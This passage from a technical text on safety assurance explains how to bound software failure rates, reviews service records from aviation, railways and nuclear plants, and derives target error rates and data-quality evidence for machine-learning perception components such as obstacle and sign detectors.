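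If a fault causes λ failures an hour, the chance that it survives *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is therefore λ × e^(−λ*T*), which has a maximum of 1/(e*T*) when λ = 1/*T*. For 1,000 hours of running, three faults might compare as follows.

| Failures per hour caused by the fault (λ) | Chance that it survives 1,000 hours | Expected contribution to the later failure rate, per hour |
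|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 0.0000099 |

No fault can contribute more than the one in the middle row, whatever its λ. If the program started with *N* faults, their combined contribution is at most *N* times that amount:

failure rate ≤ *N* / (e*T*)

If engineers need to see a fault cause *d* failures before they can find and fix it, the limit becomes *Nd*/(e*T*), as if the software had run for only *T*/*d* hours. Bishop assumes *d* is 1 during development and much larger in later operation, where diagnosis is harder.

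The formula can be used without knowing how often any particular fault causes a failure, but it assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same and that fixing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. It is also pessimistic, because it uses the worst possible λ for every fault. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread over five orders of magnitude, the actual failure rate could be about a quarter of the limit.

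They compared the limit with several sets of failure data. In an experiment on three versions of one program, with 31 distinct faults between them, most times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. The worst exception came from a fault introduced by a correction. For a type of telephone switch, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, but it fell at other times, apparently when new installations brought different patterns of use.

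In these comparisons, Bishop and Bloomfield based the fault count *N* on the faults already found, usually adding 50%. The results therefore support the formula when *N* is about right, but they do not show that a developer can predict *N* before release.

### A SIL 1 system in practice

Bishop applies the formula to a real safety-related system with 200,000 lines of new code, built using a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers found 800 faults, of which 25 (3%) were dangerous. Bishop estimates from the trend in discoveries that 20 to 40 faults, including one or two dangerous ones, remained when operational testing began.

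Final testing lasted 1,060 hours. With one dangerous fault and *d* = 1, the limit is 1/(2.718 × 1,060), or one dangerous failure in about 2,880 hours. With two dangerous faults, it is one in about 1,440 hours. The SIL 1 band starts at 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, so the guaranteed time between failures was 35 to 70 times too short. The system was still acceptable for its purpose because other safeguards would prevent most dangerous failures from causing harm.

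Another 3,000 hours of operation revealed seven more faults, none of them dangerous. The average time between failures of any kind was about 430 hours. The predicted minimum was 72 to 144 hours, so the prediction was conservative for failures in general.

The evidence on dangerous failures is much weaker. Bishop concludes that the average time between them is at least 3,000 hours, with only 63% confidence. At the more usual 95%, the same record supports a lower bound of only about 1,000 hours, which is less than the formula predicted. The record does not show that the system reached SIL 1.

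Under the formula, a program tested for 10,000 hours can meet the SIL 1 rate only if its expected number of dangerous faults is at most 0.27. This means the chance that it contains no dangerous fault must be at least about 73%. For SIL 4, the chance must be at least 99.97%. A stricter process could support a prior belief in such a probability, but each higher level requires a tenfold reduction in the expected number of dangerous faults. Bishop says it is not easy to determine how much the additional techniques reduce this number in practice.

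Bishop expects the same process to leave fewer dangerous faults in a smaller program, about 0.05 in one of 10,000 lines. That program would meet the SIL 1 rate after 10,000 hours of testing.

### The record in aviation

Aircraft software has the most impressive service record. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, count 27,012 commercial jets in service. In nearly thirty years, nobody has attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to incorrectly implemented requirements in software developed under DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C.

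This statistic leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software, as specified, delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software also followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. The statistic also leaves out failures that crews survived. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, mentions a Boeing 777 whose pilot disengaged the autopilot after a faulty air data unit upset the aircraft, and worries that people have relied on automation less than they suppose.

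The record also does not show that stricter levels work better, because it does not compare them. Daniels finds no public evidence of the defect rate at level A, or of any difference between the levels. He quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thinks the standard is effective but says that experience, conservatism and safety culture may also explain the results. If they do, a company without that culture could follow the same guidelines and produce worse software.

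Andy German reported one comparison of levels, a static analysis (which examines code without running it) of software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. The analysts found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B. Daniels (2019), who helped carry out the analysis, calls it flawed in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to the safety engineers' mailing list. Because of time pressure, the team analysed the code before anyone had tested it. Much of the extra work at level A is testing, so the analysis could not have detected the benefit of that testing. The team also looked only at levels A and B because analysing all the code would have cost too much, according to another message in that thread.

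Daniels proposes an experiment to fill the gap. One team would verify an existing open-source program to level D. A second team would verify it to level C and then do the additional work for levels B and A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show what each level adds.

### Counting hours on the railways

Short tried to find out whether SIL 4 railway signalling achieves its intended failure rate. He added up the operating hours of one type of on-board train control equipment and four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from giving trains conflicting routes.

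| Equipment | Million hours | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|
| On-board units of the European system, ERTMS | 300 | 12,950 vehicles by 2018, with only a third of the calendar hours counted |
| SSI interlockings | 150 | About 750 in service by 2007, after steady growth from 1985 |
| Westrace interlockings | 150 | 1,200 applications by 2014, installed over an assumed 20 years |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | 60 | 20,000 signals by 2014, at an assumed 50 per interlocking |
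| Elektra interlockings | 50 | 310 in service by 2016, after steady growth from 1989 |

The total is 710 million equipment-hours without a known accident caused by an unsafe failure of the equipment. To avoid claiming a rate of zero, Short assumes one accident, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. This does not show that the equipment meets SIL 4, even though the number is within the SIL 4 range, because the standards limit unsafe failures, and most of those do not lead to an accident. There may be no other train nearby, or a driver may notice the danger in time.

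Short estimates the number of unsafe signalling failures per accident from data on trains that pass a stop signal. Britain had about 200 potentially dangerous cases a year between 1992 and 2001, and four accidents in total, or one accident per 500 cases. He assumes a similar ratio for signalling, with between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per accident. This gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the band for SIL 2.

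Short attributes much of the shortfall to missing data. He speculates that doubling the interlocking hours and including 25 remote terminals and 25 axle counters for every interlocking would give a result of about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. Equipment-hours are missing because few manufacturers publish them. Failures are missing too. Short knows of two or three first-hand, but there is almost no published data on unsafe failures of electronic signalling, and a signal that wrongly shows green may go unrecorded if nobody sees it.

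Survivorship bias could make the record look better than it is. Most of the numbers come from manufacturers' data sheets, and a manufacturer is more likely to advertise a product with decades of successful use than one it withdrew because of faults. Short also assumes that all the installed units stayed in service, but he ignores units installed after each data sheet appeared, which works in the opposite direction.

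The statistical convention is also generous, because assuming one accident gives a bound with about 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, Short would have had to assume three accidents, and his range would have extended into the SIL 1 band. The larger problem for judging the effect of process is that he counted only SIL 4 equipment, some of which predates the standards. Even a complete count would need a similar count for SIL 2 equipment to show that SIL 4 development produces fewer failures than SIL 2 development.

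The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade body, makes a stronger claim from similar evidence. Its draft *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021) cites an Electric Power Research Institute review of control platforms that met the SIL 3 requirements for systematic failures. The reviewers found no evidence of a software common-cause failure, in which one defect disables several redundant units, in more than 1.6 billion hours of operation. The trade body calls the research conclusive. However, a single unit can fail dangerously without a common-cause failure, so the review does not establish that the platforms meet the SIL 3 failure rate.

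Records from American nuclear plants are also incomplete. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) found 43 relevant events in the regulator's reports for 2016 to 2023, 20 of them related to software. In a broader industry database, 109 of 178 software-related events had no known cause. The databases did not consistently record operating hours, numbers of demands or which device had failed, so the researchers could not calculate reliable component failure rates.

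### The dispute over software failure rates

Some engineers would not accept a software failure rate even with better records. According to DO-178C, the available methods for predicting software reliability did not give trustworthy results, and Daniels and Tudor defend this position. Many reliability models assume that a program has the same probability of success every time it runs, which Daniels and Tudor think is usually false.

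A program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th use works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each also gives little evidence about whether one copy will run for a week. Fixing faults does not help the statistics, because software that has failed ten times and been corrected ten times probably has more faults to find.

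One of the arguments Daniels and Tudor criticise is by Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood treat the arrival of inputs as random, as in the formula for failure probability. They add that software inherits a reliability requirement from its safety function, whether or not its developers try to demonstrate that reliability.

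Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for demonstrating it. The future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones, not just a similar one. Somebody must have detected every failure. The program must also start each use without relevant memory of earlier uses, as some nuclear protection systems do by resetting after each activation. A developer who presents 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system has more than enough for SIL 3, but Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that anyone could show that the conditions hold. In another of their examples, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

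Both pairs of authors therefore reject the common practice of adding up hours and reading off a SIL, but they disagree about what the counterexamples prove. The program with the leap-year fault does have a failure probability, which is one in 1,461 on a randomly chosen day. The four years of testing missed the fault because they did not include the relevant day. The counter's failures can also be quantified if the unit of observation is a complete run from start-up to shut-down. Daniels and Tudor have shown that the evidence is often bad, not that software has no failure rate. They themselves accept the statistical model for simple interlocks that store nothing between uses.

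Their own case for DO-178C also relies on three decades of service without certain kinds of accident. This infers future safety from past operation, although the software and aircraft change. They prefer to combine good requirements with formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Tudor's company sells a formal verification tool, and the paper reports a trial in which that tool and two other methods each found all 48 errors the organisers had planted. The tool was much faster than the other two methods, but the trial did not measure failure rates.

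Without a failure rate for the software, engineers can end up improving the wrong part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) illustrates this with a small system that fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C of 10⁻⁵. Analysts who have no figure for the software often enter an absurdly low one, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to be the only concern. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the combination of A and B contributes 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C.

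### Arguing from the product

Habli and colleagues accept that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates before release, but they do not think process compliance can make up for this. They see a "large inductive gap" between confidence in how the developers worked and the required failure rate, and propose bridging it with an argument about the software itself.

One example is the safety argument for software that must prevent an air-to-air missile from launching too early. The argument starts with the design, in which two separately written components must both permit the launch, so one faulty component is not enough to cause an early launch. This can reduce the failure rate directly, provided the components do not share a fault. The argument then uses tests and analysis to show that each component behaves as required.

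Process evidence is used in the next step, as a reason to trust those results. An assessor would want to know whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether the test cases covered every safety requirement, and whether the testers ran the final version on the real hardware. This gives the activities a specific purpose and shows which of them matter most, but it still does not produce a failure rate. Habli and colleagues concede that judging whether the confidence is sufficient for the required rate remains subjective.

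### What carries over to trained models

Bishop and Bloomfield's formula uses the number of faults, so it can apply to the code around a trained model, where engineers can count them. Faults in the model itself have no clear count. For example, the pedestrian detector misses people in dark clothing on unlit roads, and an engineer could count this as one fault, one for every posture and distance, or one for every image. If the engineer counts a million faults, the formula's upper limit after 1,060 hours of testing is 347 failures an hour, which is too high to be useful.

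Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults. Finding and fixing faults would leave its failure rate unchanged, because each fix would remove a negligible share of the failures. A model that fails on many rare and unrelated combinations of conditions comes close to this case.

Engineers also cannot correct one miss in isolation, because retraining the model changes weights that it also uses for other pedestrians. The new version may be better at detecting people in dark clothing and worse at detecting people with umbrellas. Retraining can still reduce the failure rate a lot, since a good batch of new images may improve detection for a whole group of people. But the team has to measure that improvement on the new model and cannot derive it from the number of corrected misses.

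Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions are easier to meet in one respect for a detector with fixed weights that clears its stored images after each encounter, because it has no memory to carry a problem into the next one. The overflowing counter is therefore a poor analogy for it. Detecting every failure is harder than for a boiler valve. If the detector misses someone who then steps back onto the pavement, the company learns about it only by checking the recordings. Keeping the inputs the same is also harder, because clothing, weather and street layouts change.

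Process standards for machine learning do not yet have a long service record, because they are either very new or still drafts. DO-178B dates from 1992, but its record in aviation would be a weak substitute even if it proved that DO-178B works. That record concerns software that correctly implements written requirements, and nobody has written a requirement for each thing that a trained detector does.

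The role that Habli and colleagues give to process evidence does carry over. In the delivery vehicle's small safety case, the dataset records and the audit played that role by giving an assessor reason to trust the 3,000 test encounters.

An experiment like the one Daniels proposes would also be easier with trained models, because they fail often enough for a comparison. Several teams could build the same detector with the same budget, some following a basic process and others a strict one. Testing each detector on about 2,300 independent encounters would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% miss rate from a 1% miss rate at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would need several teams, since a difference between only two detectors might come from the skill of the people who built them.

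## Deriving a target error rate for the model from a system hazard

A team cannot read off from an integrity level how many errors its model may make, and following the process for that level does not establish a failure rate either. The team has to derive the number from the harm it wants to prevent, in five steps:

1. Identify the hazard.
2. Set a tolerable rate for it.
3. Divide that rate over the parts of the system.
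4. Convert the rate per hour into a probability per demand.
5. Convert the probability per demand into an error rate per model output.

### From the hazard to a single demand

For the first step, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* recommends a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Specialists apply guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to the system's functions and ask what each deviation could cause. For a train's obstacle detector, "no" covers the case where the detector reports a clear track when something is on it.

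Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, start from this hazard for driverless freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h. They use a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3, and consider it strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

Engineers usually divide the rate with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the hazard down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and engineers add their probabilities if these are small. An AND gate joins events that must all happen together, and engineers multiply their probabilities if the events are independent. They then try different allocations until they find one that the parts can achieve and that keeps the hazard within its limit.

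The next step is to convert the hourly limit into a limit per demand. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the detector faces an obstacle or badly degraded camera input twice a day, or once every 12 hours. It may therefore fail on at most 12 × 10⁻⁷ of those occasions, or about one in 830,000. If these occasions were twice as common, the limit would be half as high, so both the assumed frequency and the error rate need evidence. The conversion makes sense only for functions with separate demands. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes between continuous and discrete operation for individual components as well as for the whole vehicle, so one component can have a limit per hour and another a limit per demand.

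No image classifier comes close to one miss in 830,000. Gleirscher and colleagues doubt that any single detection channel can yet miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their calculation. Their design combines a neural network with conventional image processing in one module, which misses an obstacle only if both channels do, with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The train has three such modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track, so the probability of a miss falls to 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per demand. That is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, nearly 300 times lower than the limit. The entire gain comes from multiplying the channels' miss probabilities, which is correct only if all six channels fail independently.

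### The aircraft braking example

Pai's system has a single channel, so the calculation doesn't include a second detector's failure probability. The system warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft when they approach a No Entry sign. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, one that slightly reduces safety margins. Aviation guidance allows 0.001 such failures per flight hour. If the pilots relied on the system to stop the aircraft, the effect would probably be more severe and the limit lower.

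The fault tree comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), with one correction by Pai. The earlier version treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, but a warning can also be missing while every part of the system is running. This matters because a self-test can detect a failed computer but not a sign that the system overlooked.

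Pai also adds the learned component's poor performance to the tree as a basic event with its own probability, although the recommended practice in aviation is to assign such probabilities only to hardware failures.

The tree's limit for missed signs is 0.0004 failures per flight. The analysis halves this to 0.0002, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and that the aircraft passes two signs. Pai gives the result both per flight and per taxi operation. These limits differ if an aircraft taxis past one sign before take-off and another after landing, because 0.0002 per flight would then allow only 0.0001 per sign.

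The number of images the detector gets of each sign depends on the time available. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second. The detector has to recognise a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for recognising the sign. Pai's twelve images in that time correspond to roughly ten a second.

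The component confirms a sign if the model has found it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the model misses seven or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss on one image and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is a binomial sum:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *m*) · *p*^*m* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *m*), for *m* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose which *m* of the twelve images are missed. For *p* = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.0000468. Eight misses add 0.0000032, and nine or more add about 0.0000002. The total is 0.00005, a quarter of the target. The sum reaches 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124, so Pai's requirement of at most 0.1 leaves some margin. It also satisfies the stricter reading of 0.0001 per sign.

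The allowed miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation rule. The model could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8% if the component needed seven. Dmitriev and colleagues used a different formula and chose five detections with a miss rate of 0.19. In the binomial sum, that combination misses 0.0004 of signs, twice Pai's target. A lower threshold also makes it easier for a few mistaken detections to trigger a false warning. Pai has not yet included false detections and acknowledges that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

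### When successive images fail together

All twelve images show the same sign within about a second, in the same light and through the same lens, so a sign that is dirty in one image is dirty in all of them. In the extreme case, the model either finds the sign in every image or misses it in every image. The confirmation rule then has no effect, and the component misses 10% of all signs, 500 times the target.

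A beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It draws a separate miss rate for each approach to a sign from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1. The rate is low on most approaches and high on a few. The more it varies between approaches, the more strongly misses on the same approach are correlated.

| Correlation between misses | Chance of missing the sign | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
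| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 360 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of only 0.01 uses up nearly all of Pai's margin. At 0.1, still a weak correlation by most standards, the model would need a recall of about 0.991, rather than 0.9, for the component to meet its target.

Such a correlation can arise without anything unusual in the model. Suppose the sun is low behind the sign on 1% of approaches, and the model misses 70% of the images on those approaches and 5% on all others. Its average miss rate is below 6%, so its recall of 0.94 meets Pai's requirement. But in low sun the component misses 88% of the signs. Its miss rate for signs over all approaches is 0.0088, which is 44 times the target, and nearly all of these misses happen in low sun.

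Pai responds that the binomial formula is only for setting the requirements, and that developers must verify them with tests on correlated sequences instead. These tests protect the final safety claim from this problem. If the component misses fewer than 0.0002 of the signs on representative approaches, it meets its target whatever the correlation, but demonstrating this takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

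Pai's reply does not justify the limit of 0.1 per image. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", and that they describe the worst tolerable behaviour because random errors lie between perfect performance and constant failure. But a model that misses all twelve images of every tenth sign also has a miss rate of 0.1, and it is far worse than one with random errors. The limit isn't strictly necessary either, because a model that missed exactly four images of every sign would have a miss rate of 0.33, and the component would never overlook a sign.

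The figure of 0.1 is therefore best used for planning. It helps a team choose a confirmation rule and screen early models, but a model that passes may still need to improve by a factor of ten. The team could find this out before training the final model by recording some complete approaches, estimating the correlation from them and recalculating the limit.

Another option is to divide the requirement by condition. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does this in a safety case template for perception in automated vehicles. For each dangerous scenario, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car, the template multiplies the probabilities that the scenario occurs, that the perception component then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and that this sequence ends in a crash. The total across all scenarios, plus an allowance for scenarios nobody has thought of, must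 fit within one risk budget.

They then split the middle probability by conditions such as rain or the oncoming car's paint, and choose a separate formula for each condition to convert error probabilities for single images into error probabilities for sequences. Raindrops may disturb each image independently, so multiplying the single-image probabilities can be reasonable. A highly reflective car stays reflective from one image to the next, so one wrong position estimate makes another more likely. For the sign detector, the team would set a separate limit for low sun, where the simple binomial sum is most misleading.

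Redundant channels, like successive images, can fail together. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000, perhaps a dark object in deep shadow, is invisible to all six channels on the freight train. At one demand every 12 hours, this alone causes 8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, more than 80 times the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module base their decisions on different pixels. The test provides useful evidence of diversity, but two channels can use different parts of an object and both miss it because all of it is dark. They also note that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a remedy only for random hardware faults, so they use UL 4600 to justify the design.

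### Choosing which errors to count

The limit of 0.1 applies only to missed signs, so overall accuracy can't show whether the model meets it. If only one image in 100 contains a sign, a model that never reports a sign is correct on 99% of images but misses every sign.

Developers of object detectors more often report average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. A detector can usually find more objects if it also reports lower-confidence detections, but it then makes more false reports. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of this trade-off, and mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over object classes. Both scores count a missed parked car 80 metres away as much as a missed car directly ahead.

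*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well several scores correlate with the collision rate in simulated driving. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a score that also requires the detected box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and to be no farther away than the object. In another experiment, training a driving model to focus more on the near side of objects reduced the collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, although the standard detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A team choosing between the two versions by the standard score would have picked the one that collided more often.

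A correlation of 0.925 is not enough to convert a score into a failure probability. Liao and colleagues try such a conversion, using a straight line to predict how far collisions at an intersection would fall with better detection. The same line predicts that no collisions would remain if automated vehicles had already prevented 86.8% of them. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on strong assumptions. A safety claim needs a count of dangerous failures, so the team has to define when an error is dangerous.

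That definition depends on an object's distance, because far-off objects may not matter yet, and on the direction of the position error for near ones. If the detector places a car closer than it is, the vehicle stops too early, but if it places the car too far away, the vehicle may hit it. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore rejects a detection if the object's nearest surface appears farther away than it really is by more than a set margin, a rule that doesn't apply when the surface appears too close.

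The class and speed of an object affect how bad a miss would be. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and reports no false ones. Its precision is 100% and its recall 55.6%, but its safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist on a possible collision course, whom the vehicle would probably kill. *EPSM* (2025) criticises this metric because its rule for deciding which objects are relevant does not work well enough in some critical situations. An object that the rule wrongly excludes has no effect on the score, however dangerous the object is.

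Evidence that such weighting improves safety is still limited. Ceccarelli (2024) noted this in *Object criticality for safer navigation* and offered partial results in which filtering objects by relevance made dangerous trajectories less likely. The lower collision rate that Liao and colleagues measured adds to this evidence, but it also comes from a benchmark, not real driving.

How long a miss lasts can matter most. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The tracking software keeps tracking the car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more consecutive misses lead to a crash, but fourteen misses scattered over a minute would be harmless.

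Counting images instead of events also distorts the estimated risk. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) tested a lidar-based detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses that lasted 17 images in total. They counted each image as an error, which gave about 12 errors an hour, and calculated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once gives one every 2.3 hours. Neither figure describes a commercial vehicle, because they used an academic detector and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. They plan to include error duration in a later version of the model.

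Salay and colleagues count only the errors that can contribute to a specific hazard, such as a missed vehicle within 20 metres, and only on images from the relevant scenario. The team could use a similar measure for the delivery vehicle. At 30 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs about 11 metres to stop. The team could count a failure whenever the component has not reported a crossing pedestrian by the time they are 15 metres away. The proportion of crossings that count as failures is a failure probability per demand, and its definition includes the distance, the class of object and the longest acceptable miss.

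### Where the tolerable rate comes from

Every number so far depends on the tolerable rate in the second step. Pai takes it from aviation guidance, and Gleirscher and colleagues take it from an integrity level. Where no accepted table exists, the team has to justify a rate another way.

Targets for road vehicles are often based on comparison with human drivers. Oboril and colleagues count 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an assumed average of 100 km/h, this is one accident in about 130,000 hours. They estimate from drone recordings of motorway traffic that a vehicle spends about 20% of its time in situations where failing to detect the vehicle ahead would cause a collision. To match human drivers, the detector could therefore make at most one severe error in about 26,000 hours. They propose that automated vehicles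 should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, which would reduce the limit to one severe error in 260,000 to 2.6 million hours.

The calculation allows missed vehicles alone to cause accidents at the full human rate, which leaves no allowance for other faults. It also assumes that detection errors are independent of dangerous situations, although heavy rain can both make drivers brake suddenly and cause the detector to miss their vehicles. Most importantly, the team has to choose which human drivers to compare the system with. The average accident rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the rate for sober, attentive drivers is a stricter standard.

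A team can also compare the new system with an existing one, as French railway law requires. American regulators apply a similar principle to many medical devices, which must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The team must then choose a reference system and know how often it fails, which Short could not establish even for railway signalling. The resulting target can also be lenient. A sign detector that finds only half the signs is an improvement over having no warning system, unless pilots start to rely on it.

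The minimum endogenous mortality principle starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. A new system must not raise that group's risk significantly. A team can apply the principle without a reference system, but it has to decide how large an increase is significant and how many hours each person spends near the system.

British law instead requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means the developer must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost too much for what they achieve. Deciding how much is too much does not directly give an error rate, so *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses ALARP alongside a numerical target, and the developer has to satisfy both. Even if the sign detector already missed fewer than 0.0002 of signs, its developer would still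 have to fit a cheap lens cleaner that prevented a tenth of the remaining misses.

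## Evidence from collecting and labelling data

A target error rate applies to the inputs a component will receive in use, but before release a team can measure errors only on the data it has collected. Training data affect how often the model fails, and test data affect how accurately the team can measure its failure rate. The second effect is much easier to quantify.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* asks for three separate datasets. Developers build the model with development data and compare versions on internal test data. Verification data stay hidden from them until they consider a model ready for release, because they could otherwise train a model that handles those particular images and still fails on similar ones. All three datasets must meet written requirements for the four properties that Ashmore and colleagues list. For the delivery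 vehicle's pedestrian detector, the evidence might look like this:

| Property | Activity | Measurement | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data match the intended use | Compare the cameras and places in the dataset with the planned operation | Share of images taken from the vehicle's camera height | Test errors resemble errors in use | How often each situation occurs |
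| Completeness: the data cover the range of conditions | Sort images by condition and look for gaps | Share of listed conditions with at least one image | The team has tried the model in each condition | How often it fails there, and what the list omits |
| Accuracy: the labels match reality | Have experts recheck a random sample | Share of wrong labels | How far the team can trust a test score | The model's own error rate |
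| Balance: the samples have a suitable distribution | Count images by class and condition | Share of images taken at night | Enough data to measure errors at night | Whether the share matches real use |

AMLAS illustrates data balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of the model's training data. That is a good reason to test the model separately on women, but the percentage does not measure how often the model fails for them.

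### Standard measures of data quality

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), part 2 of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, has measures for all four properties and for others such as diversity and representativeness. According to *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), the series defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own data requirements for a specific context. A dataset can therefore get a perfect score without having any images of people in dark clothing, if the organisation didn't require them.

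In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) tried to implement the standard's measures in software. Most of the measures divide the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies, but the standard often does not specify how to decide whether an item meets the requirement. Software can calculate some measures from the data alone, such as the share of missing labels. Others need a parameter, such as the valid range of a value, which an expert can set or the software can learn from clean data. Jung and colleagues could not automate the representativeness ratio because it needs expert judgement, yet representativeness is essential for estimating a failure probability.

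They also tested whether quality scores drop when a model's performance does. They trained a model to predict which patients had fallen, using a dataset of 745,380 synthetic patient records. They kept the training records clean and corrupted the test records with missing entries, wrong risk categories, ages off by a century and mistyped diagnosis codes. When half the cells in the affected columns were corrupted, the model's ROC-AUC dropped from 0.879 to 0.776. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who fell than to a random patient who did not, so the share of such pairs in the wrong order rose from about 12% to 22%.

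The quality score for values within the valid range fell from 1 to 0.5, while the score for consistent formatting fell only to 0.993. In a separate test on hospital data, Jung and colleagues replaced half the values in some columns with other values from the same column. The score for syntactic accuracy changed by just 0.004, because the wrong values were still valid. Similarly, a check for valid labels would not detect a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist.

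A team can use such scores to notice that its data have deteriorated, but it can't convert the scores into failure rates. The experiment also measured only how a trained model performs on bad inputs, not how much its errors would fall with better training data.

### Representativeness and reweighting

Suppose the team tests its detector on 1,900 images taken by day and 100 taken at night. It finds 19 errors by day (1%) and 20 at night (20%). The overall error rate is 39 in 2,000, or 1.95%, which is correct for a vehicle that spends 5% of its time driving at night:

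0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

If night driving makes up 30% of use instead, the same weighted sum gives:

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%

The team can make this correction without collecting new images. It weights each image by its condition's share of real use divided by that condition's share of the test set. A night image gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and a day image gets 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. The 39 errors then count as 134 out of 2,000, an error rate of 6.7%.

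Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it depends mostly on 100 night images. If the images are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 4.3% to 9.1%. A random sample of about 430 images from real use would have been as precise. With 1,000 images by day and 1,000 at night, the interval would have been less than half as wide. That balanced set would have an unweighted error rate of 10.5%, which is wrong for either pattern of use, but the set would be better for estimating the error rate under both.

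Verification data in particular need reweighting because, under AMLAS, they should focus on challenging conditions, such as driving in fog and rain on an icy road while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side.

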